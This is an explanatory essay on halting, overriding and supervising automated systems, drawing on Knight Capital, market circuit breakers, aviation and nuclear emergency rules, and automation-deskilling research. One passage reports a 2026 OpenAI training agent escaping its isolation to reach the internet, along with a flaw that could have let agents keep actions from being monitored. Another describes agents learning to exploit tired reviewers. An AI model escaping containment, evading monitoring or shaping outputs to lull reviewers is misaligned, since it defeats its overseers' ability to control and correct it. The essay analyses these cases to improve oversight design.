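The crew of Lion Air Flight 610 had controls for both of the first two powers. They repeatedly overrode MCAS with the trim switches but never used the cut-out switches to halt it.

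| Power | Who usually holds it | What triggers it | How fast it works | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Staff on duty or an automatic device | A reading passes a limit, or the machine misbehaves | Milliseconds to minutes | Someone authorises a restart, or a timer runs out |
| Override | The operator responsible for the decision | The operator disagrees with one action | As fast as the operator can judge the case | By itself, once that action is over |
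| Suspension of rules | A named role, such as the pilot in command, or a public body | Obeying the rules would make an emergency worse | Seconds for a pilot, days for a parliament | The emergency ends, or a fixed period runs out |

Different people can hold the three powers. If stopping a machine causes little disruption, any junior operator can have the right to halt it, but this doesn't justify letting the same operator change its limits.

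### A halt needs a safe state

A share-trading program is easy to stop safely because it can stop sending orders. The firm still owns whatever the program bought and may lose money on it, but the program no longer adds to the mistake.

An aircraft has no safe stopped state until it is on the ground. Switching off a power grid causes the harm its operators are trying to prevent. For both, a useful stop has to be a planned sequence, such as flying to a runway or disconnecting some districts to keep the rest supplied.

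An AI agent that summarises documents can stop safely at any moment, but one that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database might leave some of them unusable. Designers can reduce this risk by making the agent work in small steps, each of which leaves the records usable.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop its software, although the software had an obvious safe state. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

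One of Knight Capital's trading functions split customers' orders into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code without retesting the function. When new orders activated the function in 2012, it kept trading after they were complete. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

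Knight had several chances to stop sooner. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff noticed a huge position building up in one account. At their average rate of growth, the unwanted positions would have passed the account's $2 million limit in about a second, but the limit did not stop orders automatically and the monitoring screen did not display it.

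Knight also had no procedure for halting the order router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Staff looked for the fault while the software kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

A simple calculation shows why they should have disconnected it first. Suppose that a needless disconnection costs $2 million in lost business and that finding the fault takes ten minutes. Let *p* be the probability that the software is really malfunctioning. Halting before investigating is better when:

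*p* × $100 million > (1 − *p*) × $2 million

This holds whenever *p* is above about 2%. Even if a needless disconnection cost $25 million, the threshold would be only 20%. The result would be different for an aircraft, where switching off the controls to look for a fault could cause a crash.

Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build them. The firm settled with the SEC for $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks (SEC, 2013).

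### Market-wide circuit breakers

After the crash of October 1987, US stock exchanges introduced an automatic halt for the whole market. The current rules compare the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with its previous close.

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

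The trading halt is automatic, so nobody has to decide during a crash whether things are bad enough to stop trading. It gives people time to read the news, find cash and reconsider their orders, and it ends by itself unless the index has fallen 20%.

The 7% breaker stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March it did so about a second after the market opened. The index finished those four days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%, and never reached the second threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without harming it. This conclusion is plausible, but the group included the exchanges that run the breakers, and nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

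#### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A trading halt can worsen a sell-off if people sell early because they fear being unable to sell during the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect, because prices seem to be drawn towards the threshold that triggers the halt. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) use a mathematical model to show that a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile near the threshold and increase the chance of reaching it.

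China's experience in January 2016 fits this prediction. Its new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices reached the second threshold within minutes of the pause ending on 4 January, and within about one minute on 7 January. Regulators suspended the breaker after four trading days. Frightened investors might have sold just as fast without it, but the two-point gap between the thresholds gave them a reason to sell quickly, before the market closed for the day.

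Evidence from daily price limits on single shares is more systematic but mixed. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) used detailed trading data from Taiwan and found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit. It found only weak evidence that they accelerated towards the lower limit, which is closer to the case of a crash.

The US trading halts in 2020 cannot settle whether the magnet effect exists. On three of the four days, the index hit the threshold within about five minutes of the opening, so there was little trading before the halt to study. The effect is probably real in some markets, and its size seems to depend on how the halts are designed. Short halts and widely spaced thresholds give people less reason to rush to trade before a halt.

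### OpenAI's halt and training pause

An automatic halt can also fail. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got round its isolation and reached the internet. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

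#### Who may order a halt

OpenAI already had a rule for serious alerts, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company's safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to prove an alert false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. Staff who are unsure are therefore expected to stop, whereas uncertainty at Knight led to more trading. If the September alert fell under this rule, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

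The research team may be reluctant to interrupt its own work, so involving the other two is sensible. But the rule does not name anyone to settle a disagreement between them.

In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the maximum delay between a decision to intervene and the end of model output as 35 seconds. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the mechanism:

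1. A monitoring model checks what the job is doing. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or pauses the job itself.
2. To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. When the job next requests output from its model, the server checks whether it still has permission and refuses.

The delay occurs because servers briefly store earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers, which include all research on OpenAI's most advanced models. This default suits research, where a false halt mainly delays work, but it would be terrible for a power grid. A halt cannot recall a message an agent has already sent or, by itself, end a program the agent has started.

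The speed of the switch matters less than the time people take to use it. In the September case, the run would have ended after about 43 minutes if the alert had taken 12 minutes, checking a full 30 minutes and the halt 35 seconds. The run actually lasted about 162 minutes. An instant halt would barely change the total, while a working automatic stop would remove most of it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, places these controls within a larger system of oversight. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that an internal safety group can review decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises them.

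Some American politicians want people outside the companies to have the power to stop a system too. One bill that Stan describes would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system slowed or shut down, while another would leave that decision to the companies. A company can act faster and knows its system better, but it loses money when it shuts the system down. There is a good case for letting either party halt a training run. The case is weaker for a service that hospitals depend on, because a mistaken halt could do real harm.

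#### What restarting requires

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company would resume only after validating its fixes and completing more adversarial testing. OpenAI would not resume training the model that escaped, and planned a new training run in its place.

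OpenAI tested its restricted environments by having teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also added network blocks in two independent layers, 日本時事新聞 reports. After a more serious breach in July, OpenAI had checked each paused job before letting it resume, so some jobs could restart before others.

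These conditions are better than a promise to be careful, but OpenAI set them, did the testing and decided when it had passed. "Validated" has no fixed meaning. If agents failed to escape in 300 independent attempts, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 1%, and real attempts by similar agents are not independent. In a separate review, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. Reuters reports that they had not verified the fixes.

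OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration. The documentation would at least give outsiders something specific to dispute.

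The stock market restarts on a timer after a halt, which makes sense because closing it harms people who need to sell, and the harm grows with time. OpenAI required evidence before restarting a paused training run. This also makes sense, because such a pause mostly delays the company, and the people who want to restart should have to show that it is safe.

### Legal powers to break the rules

The power to halt or override a system is little help to a pilot when the safest course breaks the rules. US aviation regulation 14 CFR 91.3 gives the pilot in command final authority over the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in Part 91 "to the extent required to meet that emergency". For example, aircraft below 10,000 feet must normally stay under 250 knots, but a crew with smoke in the cabin could fly faster to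 reach a runway. The regulator can later require a written report.

American nuclear plants have a similar power under 10 CFR 50.54(x), with more conditions. Staff may take reasonable action that departs from the plant's licence conditions or technical specifications if:

- there is an emergency, and the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety;
- no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.

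A licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand, and the plant must notify the regulator within an hour. A pilot needs nobody's approval, which makes sense because there may be only seconds to act and nobody more senior on board.

If a rule allows exceptions, people may use them for convenience. But without an exception, staff have to choose between obeying a rule that will hurt someone and breaking it, and those who break it have a reason to hide what they did. A legal power to break the rule, with a duty to report each use, makes it more likely that the regulator will hear about bad rules and fix them.

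### Safeguards from constitutional theory

Governments have long faced the problem of granting emergency powers without letting them destroy the normal constitutional order. *The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) examines how constitutions do this, starting with the dictatorship of the Roman Republic. In a crisis, the Senate could call for a dictator, and a consul (one of the two chief magistrates) would name someone else to the office. The dictator served for at most six months and had to restore normal government, but could not permanently change it.

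This arrangement has three safeguards: whoever exercises the powers does not declare the emergency, the powers are limited in scope, and they expire automatically. Modern constitutions usually add later review by a parliament or court. Ferejohn and Pasquino contrast the Roman model with stable modern democracies, which mostly handle emergencies through ordinary legislation. This keeps parliament involved but can leave emergency measures in permanent law.

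A time limit on emergency powers does little if the powers are easy to renew. American presidents renewed the national emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, every year for more than four decades. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that each extension of an emergency should need a larger majority, rising to 80% of the legislature. Even a strict time limit needs someone able to enforce it. Roman dictators were limited to six months, but Sulla and later Julius Caesar held the office without that limit.

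The pilot both declares the emergency and uses the emergency power. The power's narrow purpose, short duration and later review partly compensate for the lack of a separate person to declare the emergency. The pilot also has an unusually strong reason to be careful because they are on board.

### When the emergency power belongs to a machine

Suppose a hospital uses an AI security agent that may normally disconnect only single computers. During a cyberattack, it may disconnect whole departments without asking. Some of the four safeguards carry over to such an agent better than others.

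It becomes more important that the agent using emergency powers is not also the one declaring the emergency. If the agent can declare an emergency itself and mistakes a software update for an attack, that single error also gives it the power to act on the mistake. An agent rewarded for stopping attacks may also learn to find emergencies too often. A security manager could declare the emergency if there are minutes to spare. Otherwise, a separate detector can do so, provided it uses different data from the agent's.

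Limits on emergency powers are easier to enforce on a machine than on a person, because engineers can withhold the access the machine would need to exceed its authority. But the limits are harder to specify for a machine. A phrase such as "to the extent required" works for pilots because they usually understand the purpose of the speed limit, whereas an automated agent may not. Engineers can instead give the agent a fixed list of extra actions, but the list may omit the one needed to respond to an unforeseen attack.

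An advanced AI system might well interpret an open-ended standard sensibly, but this is hard to test beforehand because open-ended emergency power is meant for situations that nobody has foreseen. For now, it seems wiser to give the machine a list of permitted actions and leave the open-ended power to a person. Where no person could act in time, this means accepting that some emergencies will go badly because the right action was not on the list.

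Automatic expiry carries over well. The agent's extra access can lapse after ten minutes unless the security manager renews it, so ending that access does not depend on the agent's cooperation. But time alone is a poor limit on a fast machine, such as Knight's software, which averaged almost 1,500 trades a second. The hospital should therefore also cap the number of departments that the agent may disconnect. When the access expires, the agent should be unable to take new actions, but its earlier ones should not be reversed automatically, because reconnecting an infected department could restart the attack.

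Later review has only some of the same benefits when a machine, rather than a person, uses emergency powers. It can reveal a bad rule or a faulty detector, which engineers can then correct. A pilot who expects an investigation also has a reason to behave well during the emergency, because the pilot could lose their licence. The hospital cannot rely on that deterrent with a machine, but it can hold the people who granted the power to account.

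Review also requires records that the agent cannot alter or avoid. According to Reuters, one of the flaws that METR and Redwood found could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The hospital should therefore store its logs on a system the agent cannot reach. It should also be able to stop the agent at any point during the emergency. Cutting off the agent would leave departments disconnected, so staff also need a way to reconnect them by hand.

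## How human skill and attention decline, and how to maintain them

Every manual fallback, such as hospital staff reconnecting a department by hand, assumes that people keep abilities they rarely use. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation itself weakens those abilities. She was writing about industrial plants, but researchers have since applied her argument to cockpits, hospitals and AI agents.

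### The ironies of automation

The argument has four steps:

1. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which mostly means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. People are bad at watching something that almost never goes wrong.
3. Skill and knowledge fade without use, so an operator who has only watched for years is less able to take over.
4. Takeovers happen when something is wrong, so the operator then needs more skill than usual.

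It follows that the more reliable the machine is, the less prepared people are for the emergencies that justify keeping them there.

Bainbridge gives an example of the third step. An experienced operator who changes the output of a process makes few adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. A novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An expert who is out of practice behaves like the novice, and can't tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own clumsy control.

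Operators need up-to-date knowledge of the plant's state as well as skill. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly takes over from automated control has had no such preparation.

Bainbridge also suspected that early automated plants relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand. The next generation of operators would not have those skills. At one plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

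The first and last steps are hard to dispute. The claims about attention and skill need evidence.

### Attention

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to notice rare signals as they keep watching for them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s by asking people to watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report an occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

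Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work for the claim that nobody can watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. This slightly overstates the problem, since Mackworth's volunteers still caught most of the signals, but missing a quarter of the faults in a reactor would be unacceptable. An automatic alarm can replace the human watcher, but someone then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

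Complacency is a different problem, in which people check a machine too rarely because it has worked well so far. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues had volunteers do several flight tasks at once while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. Volunteers who only had to monitor the engines caught nearly all the failures.

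Complacency seems to depend heavily on what else people have to do. Research on driving suggests the same. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers who turned to other tasks while using automation were less aware of their surroundings than manual drivers. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partial automation as mixed.

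Even a fully attentive supervisor cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer was installed because it decides faster and weighs more information than a person can. The supervisor can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

### More automation, worse failures?

If the argument is right, more automation should improve routine performance and make failures worse. The best-known test is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. Within each experiment, they ranked a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or took over later stages, such as choosing or carrying out an action.

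They then measured how consistently each outcome rose or fell with that ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Outcome | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Routine performance | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation fails | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

More automation tends to improve routine performance but worsen human performance when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The harm was most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to selecting the action, since people who no longer have to choose can stop thinking about the situation. This favours grid software that diagnoses a fault but leaves the operator to choose the response, provided there is time.

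Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the result applies to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and those four show little sign of the trade-off. In their own experiment, licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator became more aware of the situation as automation increased, and their performance did not change.

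This is a serious objection to using the meta-analysis as a design rule. But only one of the five experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning cite against the meta-analysis measured manual performance after the automation failed, and it found no effect. The evidence that professionals avoid the lumberjack effect is therefore about as weak as the evidence that they show it.

These experiments were also too short to show what happens to a skill over years, though they can show people losing track of a situation.

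### Skill in the cockpit

Airline pilots have worked with advanced automation for decades. In 2014, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues reported testing 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised.

The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed, which the crew of Flight 447 also struggled to do. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

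The study was small and had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so it can't prove that automation caused the gaps. Its finding on hand-flying also seems to conflict with that of Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016), who tested 126 airline pilots and found that those with less recent practice flew a manual approach less precisely. Both results could be right, since a skill can lose precision and still be good enough.

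If thinking skills do fade first, a few manual landings a month will not preserve the skills that matter most. Pilots would also need to practice navigating and diagnosing faults without help.

### Skill in the clinic

Colonoscopy provides better measurements. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers.

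Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on only some days. The researchers compared only examinations done without the software. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before installation and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

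Nobody had randomly assigned doctors to be exposed to AI, so other changes could explain the result:

- The patients differed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger.
- The doctors were busier. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI, and the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking.
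- Some of the early rates may have been unusually high by chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates fell furthest. The five female doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors went from 25.2% to the same 22.4%.
- The doctors knew when the software was off, and may have tried less hard on those days.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the software was introduced. Either the loss of skill outweighed the software's help, or something else, such as the busier schedule, lowered detection rates both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

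#### Attempts to replicate it

Two other studies have found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 Norwegian doctors who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years with the software in half of its examination rooms (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*).

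| Study | Unaided examinations compared | When doctors worked unaided | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 1,443 | Before AI, then between days with it | 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | 2,120 | Before AI, then after its removal | 28.3% to 27.2%, not significant |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors | 1,154 | Before AI, then after its removal | 31.9% to 36.3%, not significant |
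| Okumura and colleagues | 2,356 | While AI ran in other rooms | No decline |

The Norwegian figures count any polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so they are not directly comparable with the others. The margin of error for the experienced doctors rules out a drop as large as the Polish one. However, these doctors had found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have largely ignored it and never come to depend on it.

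Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that deskilling occurs while doctors use AI and disappears after they stop. The Japanese result counts against this because doctors there used AI throughout. However, three years of ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

The Polish study's lead researchers called it hypothesis-generating in a published reply to letters about it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also treats it as an early signal. At present, a temporary drop in how hard doctors look seems at least as likely as a lasting loss of skill. Hospitals need to know which it is, because a reminder might fix a drop in effort, but lost skill requires retraining.

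### Does overseeing AI agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to do their own work while judging each step the agent takes. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, so the user takes shortcuts. The user also gets less practice at looking for evidence and weighing alternatives. People who learn a job with an agent may never acquire the expertise they need to check it.

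Mitchell and colleagues draw some of their evidence from programming. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, assumed code was correct if it passed its tests, and grew distant from the code they had to review. Mitchell and colleagues also cite developers' accounts of struggling to stay engaged, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

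This evidence supports the claim about attention better than the claim about lost ability. Shortcuts show how people behave while they use an agent, and reduced connectivity during an easier task may just reflect less effort. To show that supervising agents reduces people's skill, researchers would have to test their unaided ability to find errors before and after months of supervision. Such a loss is plausible, but the colonoscopy studies give reason not to assume it.

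Mitchell and colleagues' most original argument is that training could worsen reviewers' inattention. Developers use people's approvals as a sign that an agent has done well, but a tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly. Training on those approvals could teach the agent to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer less careful. They present this loop as a possibility that could arise without anyone intending it. A company could test for it by checking whether approved actions later turned out to be sound.

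Proposed supports for reviewers include regular work without AI, planted errors, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. Reviewers should also not benefit when the agent's work is approved. Several of these measures work even if reviewers don't realise their attention has slipped. Organisations could also track whether reviewers spend less time on each review while approving just as much, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to game the measure.

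### Can new skills replace old ones?

Losing a skill is not always a problem. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They compare this shift to the use of calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

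Some evidence supports them. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures, though it studied only six doctors. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which the software raised adenoma detection for doctors of every skill level.

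Patients can therefore benefit even if unaided skill declines. Let *u* be the detection rate before AI, *v* the unaided rate after doctors get used to it, *a* the rate with AI, and *q* the share of examinations in which AI is available. Patients are better off on average if:

*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *v* > *u*

Suppose doctors' unaided detection rate falls from 28% to 22%, but they detect 33% with AI. Patients then gain overall if the software is available for more than about 55% of examinations, so a hospital whose software almost always works would accept the decline in unaided detection.

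Such an average is misleading when the machine tends to fail in the hardest cases, as with a grid controller that reaches its limits during a cascade. Replacing the old skill is reasonable if:

- the work can wait when the tool is unavailable, as a colonoscopy usually can;
- people can spot the tool's errors without the old skill, as when a rough estimate exposes a mistyped sum;
- somebody teaches and tests the new supervisory skill.

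A skill that seems obsolete can become necessary again. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars once satellites made it seem obsolete, then brought it back in 2015 because an attacker might disable the satellites.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to learn their weaknesses. The second argument seems stronger, because a supervisor's experience with last year's agent may do little to help them catch this year's errors.

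### Ways to maintain skill and attention

No study has compared the main methods directly, so any ranking is partly a judgement.

| Method | What it can maintain | Strength of the evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled manual operation | Everyday skill and knowledge of the system | Moderate for pilots' hand-flying, weak elsewhere | Worse routine results during practice |
| Simulators | Responses to rare faults | Good for faults the designers know about | Equipment and staff time |
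| Seeded faults | Attention and willingness to report a problem | Good for visual search, little for AI agents | Extra checks, possible loss of trust |
| Rotation and breaks | Attention | Good for long watches | More staff |
| Licensing checks | A minimum standard | Good at finding known weaknesses | Examiners, and cover for staff who fail |

#### Manual operation and simulators

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, but the Polish study is a reason not to rely on this alone. Its doctors' detection rate fell even though they still did 47% of their examinations without AI, far more manual practice than most organisations would schedule. If the fall was real, that practice was not enough to prevent it.

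The doctors may have lacked feedback. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually never finds out. A hospital could run the software silently and reveal its marks before the examination ends, so that the doctor learns from any miss and the patient loses little. If doctors instead practise with no AI at all, then at the Polish rates they would find adenomas in about three fewer patients per 100 than they would with it. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods without AI and to audit performance with and without it separately, which would at least show the size of the problem.

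Simulators let operators practice without putting patients or passengers at risk. Bainbridge notes that a primitive simulator can teach how a process behaves, but that learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. A full flight simulator can cost more than $10 million. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so training for unknown faults has to teach general problem-solving strategies. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence.

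#### Seeded faults

Airport X-ray machines sometimes add a false image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the machine reveals that the image was false; otherwise, it reports the miss. Screeners see more threats this way than passengers carry, and the airport learns how many each screener catches.

People miss rare things more often than common ones. In experiments with simulated baggage, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that volunteers missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the images, but 30% of targets that appeared in 1% of them. They later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again, but also increased false alarms.

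The same method could help the approver in the earlier example, who checks 50 of an AI agent's actions a day and meets a harmful one about every 20 working days. Planting one harmful action a day would add 2% to the workload and make harmful actions about 21 times as common. It would also help measure how many the approver catches. If the approver caught 14 of the 20 planted in a month, the true catch rate would be between about 46% and 88%. If the approver kept catching the same share for a year, the range would narrow to roughly 64% to 76%.

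Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate at which a computer fails, because operators would stop trusting it. The airport images largely avoid this problem because they imitate a dangerous passenger, not a faulty machine. But a harmful action planted among an agent's proposals would look like the agent's own mistake. Telling the reviewer immediately that it was a test should help, and the system must be unable to carry out the planted action. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests, so somebody has to keep inventing new ones.

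#### Rotation and licensing checks

European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. This limit fits the vigilance decrement, a decline in attention that begins within half an hour of continuous monitoring. Rotating between tasks helps preserve a skill only if one of the other tasks is the same work done without automation.

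American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their licences active. They also take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. The minimum number of shifts keeps them familiar with the plant, but in a highly automated control room it may mostly give them practice at watching. The operating test is more useful because it can require them to handle a fault. Even so, a test reveals only the weaknesses it covers, and staff will prepare for whatever is on it.

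A sensible combination for a control room would be short watches, realistic simulator sessions that include diagnosis, and an annual test with some unfamiliar faults. For people who approve an agent's actions, seeded faults are probably the best first step, because they take little effort and show whether anything else is needed.

### Who pays

In the first years after automating, a company spends almost nothing on fallback skills because its operators learned them under the old system. As those operators retire, the company has to pay for simulators and spare staff every year to maintain the skills. The benefit appears only when the automation fails, and much of it goes to the public.

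Suppose a machine fails seriously once every 20 years, and such a failure becomes a disaster 30% of the time with unpractised operators and 10% of the time with practised ones. If a disaster costs $1 billion, practice saves an average of $10 million a year. If practice costs $2 million a year, it saves five times what it costs. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, practice would save it an average of only $1 million a year, and it would lose money by paying for it.

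A manager who stays for five years has even less reason to keep the programme. Cutting it saves $10 million over that time and lowers the chance of avoiding a disaster from about 97.5% to about 93%, so the cut will nearly always look like a success. Nobody can tell from five quiet years whether the operators were still capable. Regular test results would show the decline much sooner, though the manager may be tempted to cut the tests as well. A regulator can remove that temptation by making practice and testing a condition of the licence.

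Users of AI agents bear much of the burden of maintaining their own skill and attention. Mitchell and colleagues complain that developers tell people to check an agent's work but give them almost no means of doing so. A developer could build planted errors and review records into the product once, far more cheaply than each customer could, but it has little reason to do so if buyers compare agents only by speed and price.

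Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training. But if the machine in the example failed only once in 200 years, practice would cost $2 million a year and save the public an average of $1 million. Ending practice could then be reasonable, but the company would have to stop relying on its operators as a fallback and build a machine that can reach a safe state without them.

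## How much one supervisor can oversee

Even a skilled and attentive supervisor can deal with only a limited number of machines in an hour. Companies automate partly to save labour, so they have a reason to give each supervisor more machines as the machines improve.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can manage at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich (2003) calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a machine keeps working acceptably after the person turns away from it, and interaction time, which is how long the person then needs to get it going again.

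Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot can search a building alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help. Its fan-out is 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6, because the operator can help each of the other five robots while this one works.

The formula assumes that the robots take turns. If they need help at random moments, several will sometimes stop at once, and at other times the operator will have nothing to do. A standard queueing model then gives an average of about four robots working, one getting help and one waiting, even though the operator is idle almost a fifth of the time.

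Interaction time includes choosing a robot, understanding its situation, deciding what it should do and turning that decision into commands. Olsen and Goodrich think the need to understand each new situation is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. An operator who switches to another robot's front camera has to remember or find out what is beside and behind that robot. If this adds a minute to each interaction, fan-out in the example drops from 6 to about 4.3. The extra time tends to grow with the number of robots, so a fan-out figure measured with two robots will be too high for ten.

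Neglect time can also be misleading. A designer can lengthen it just by making the robot slower, and operators who distrust a robot shorten it by intervening before they need to. A fan-out figure therefore applies only to a particular combination of people, machines and task.

### When many machines need help at once

Suppose a company runs 100 driverless vehicles and a remote worker needs two minutes to handle each request for help.

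| | Routine day | City-wide disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Time between one vehicle's requests | 2 hours | 5 minutes |
| Requests from the whole fleet | 50 an hour | 1,200 an hour |
| Fan-out | 60 | 2.5 |
| Staff busy on average | 1.7 | 40 |

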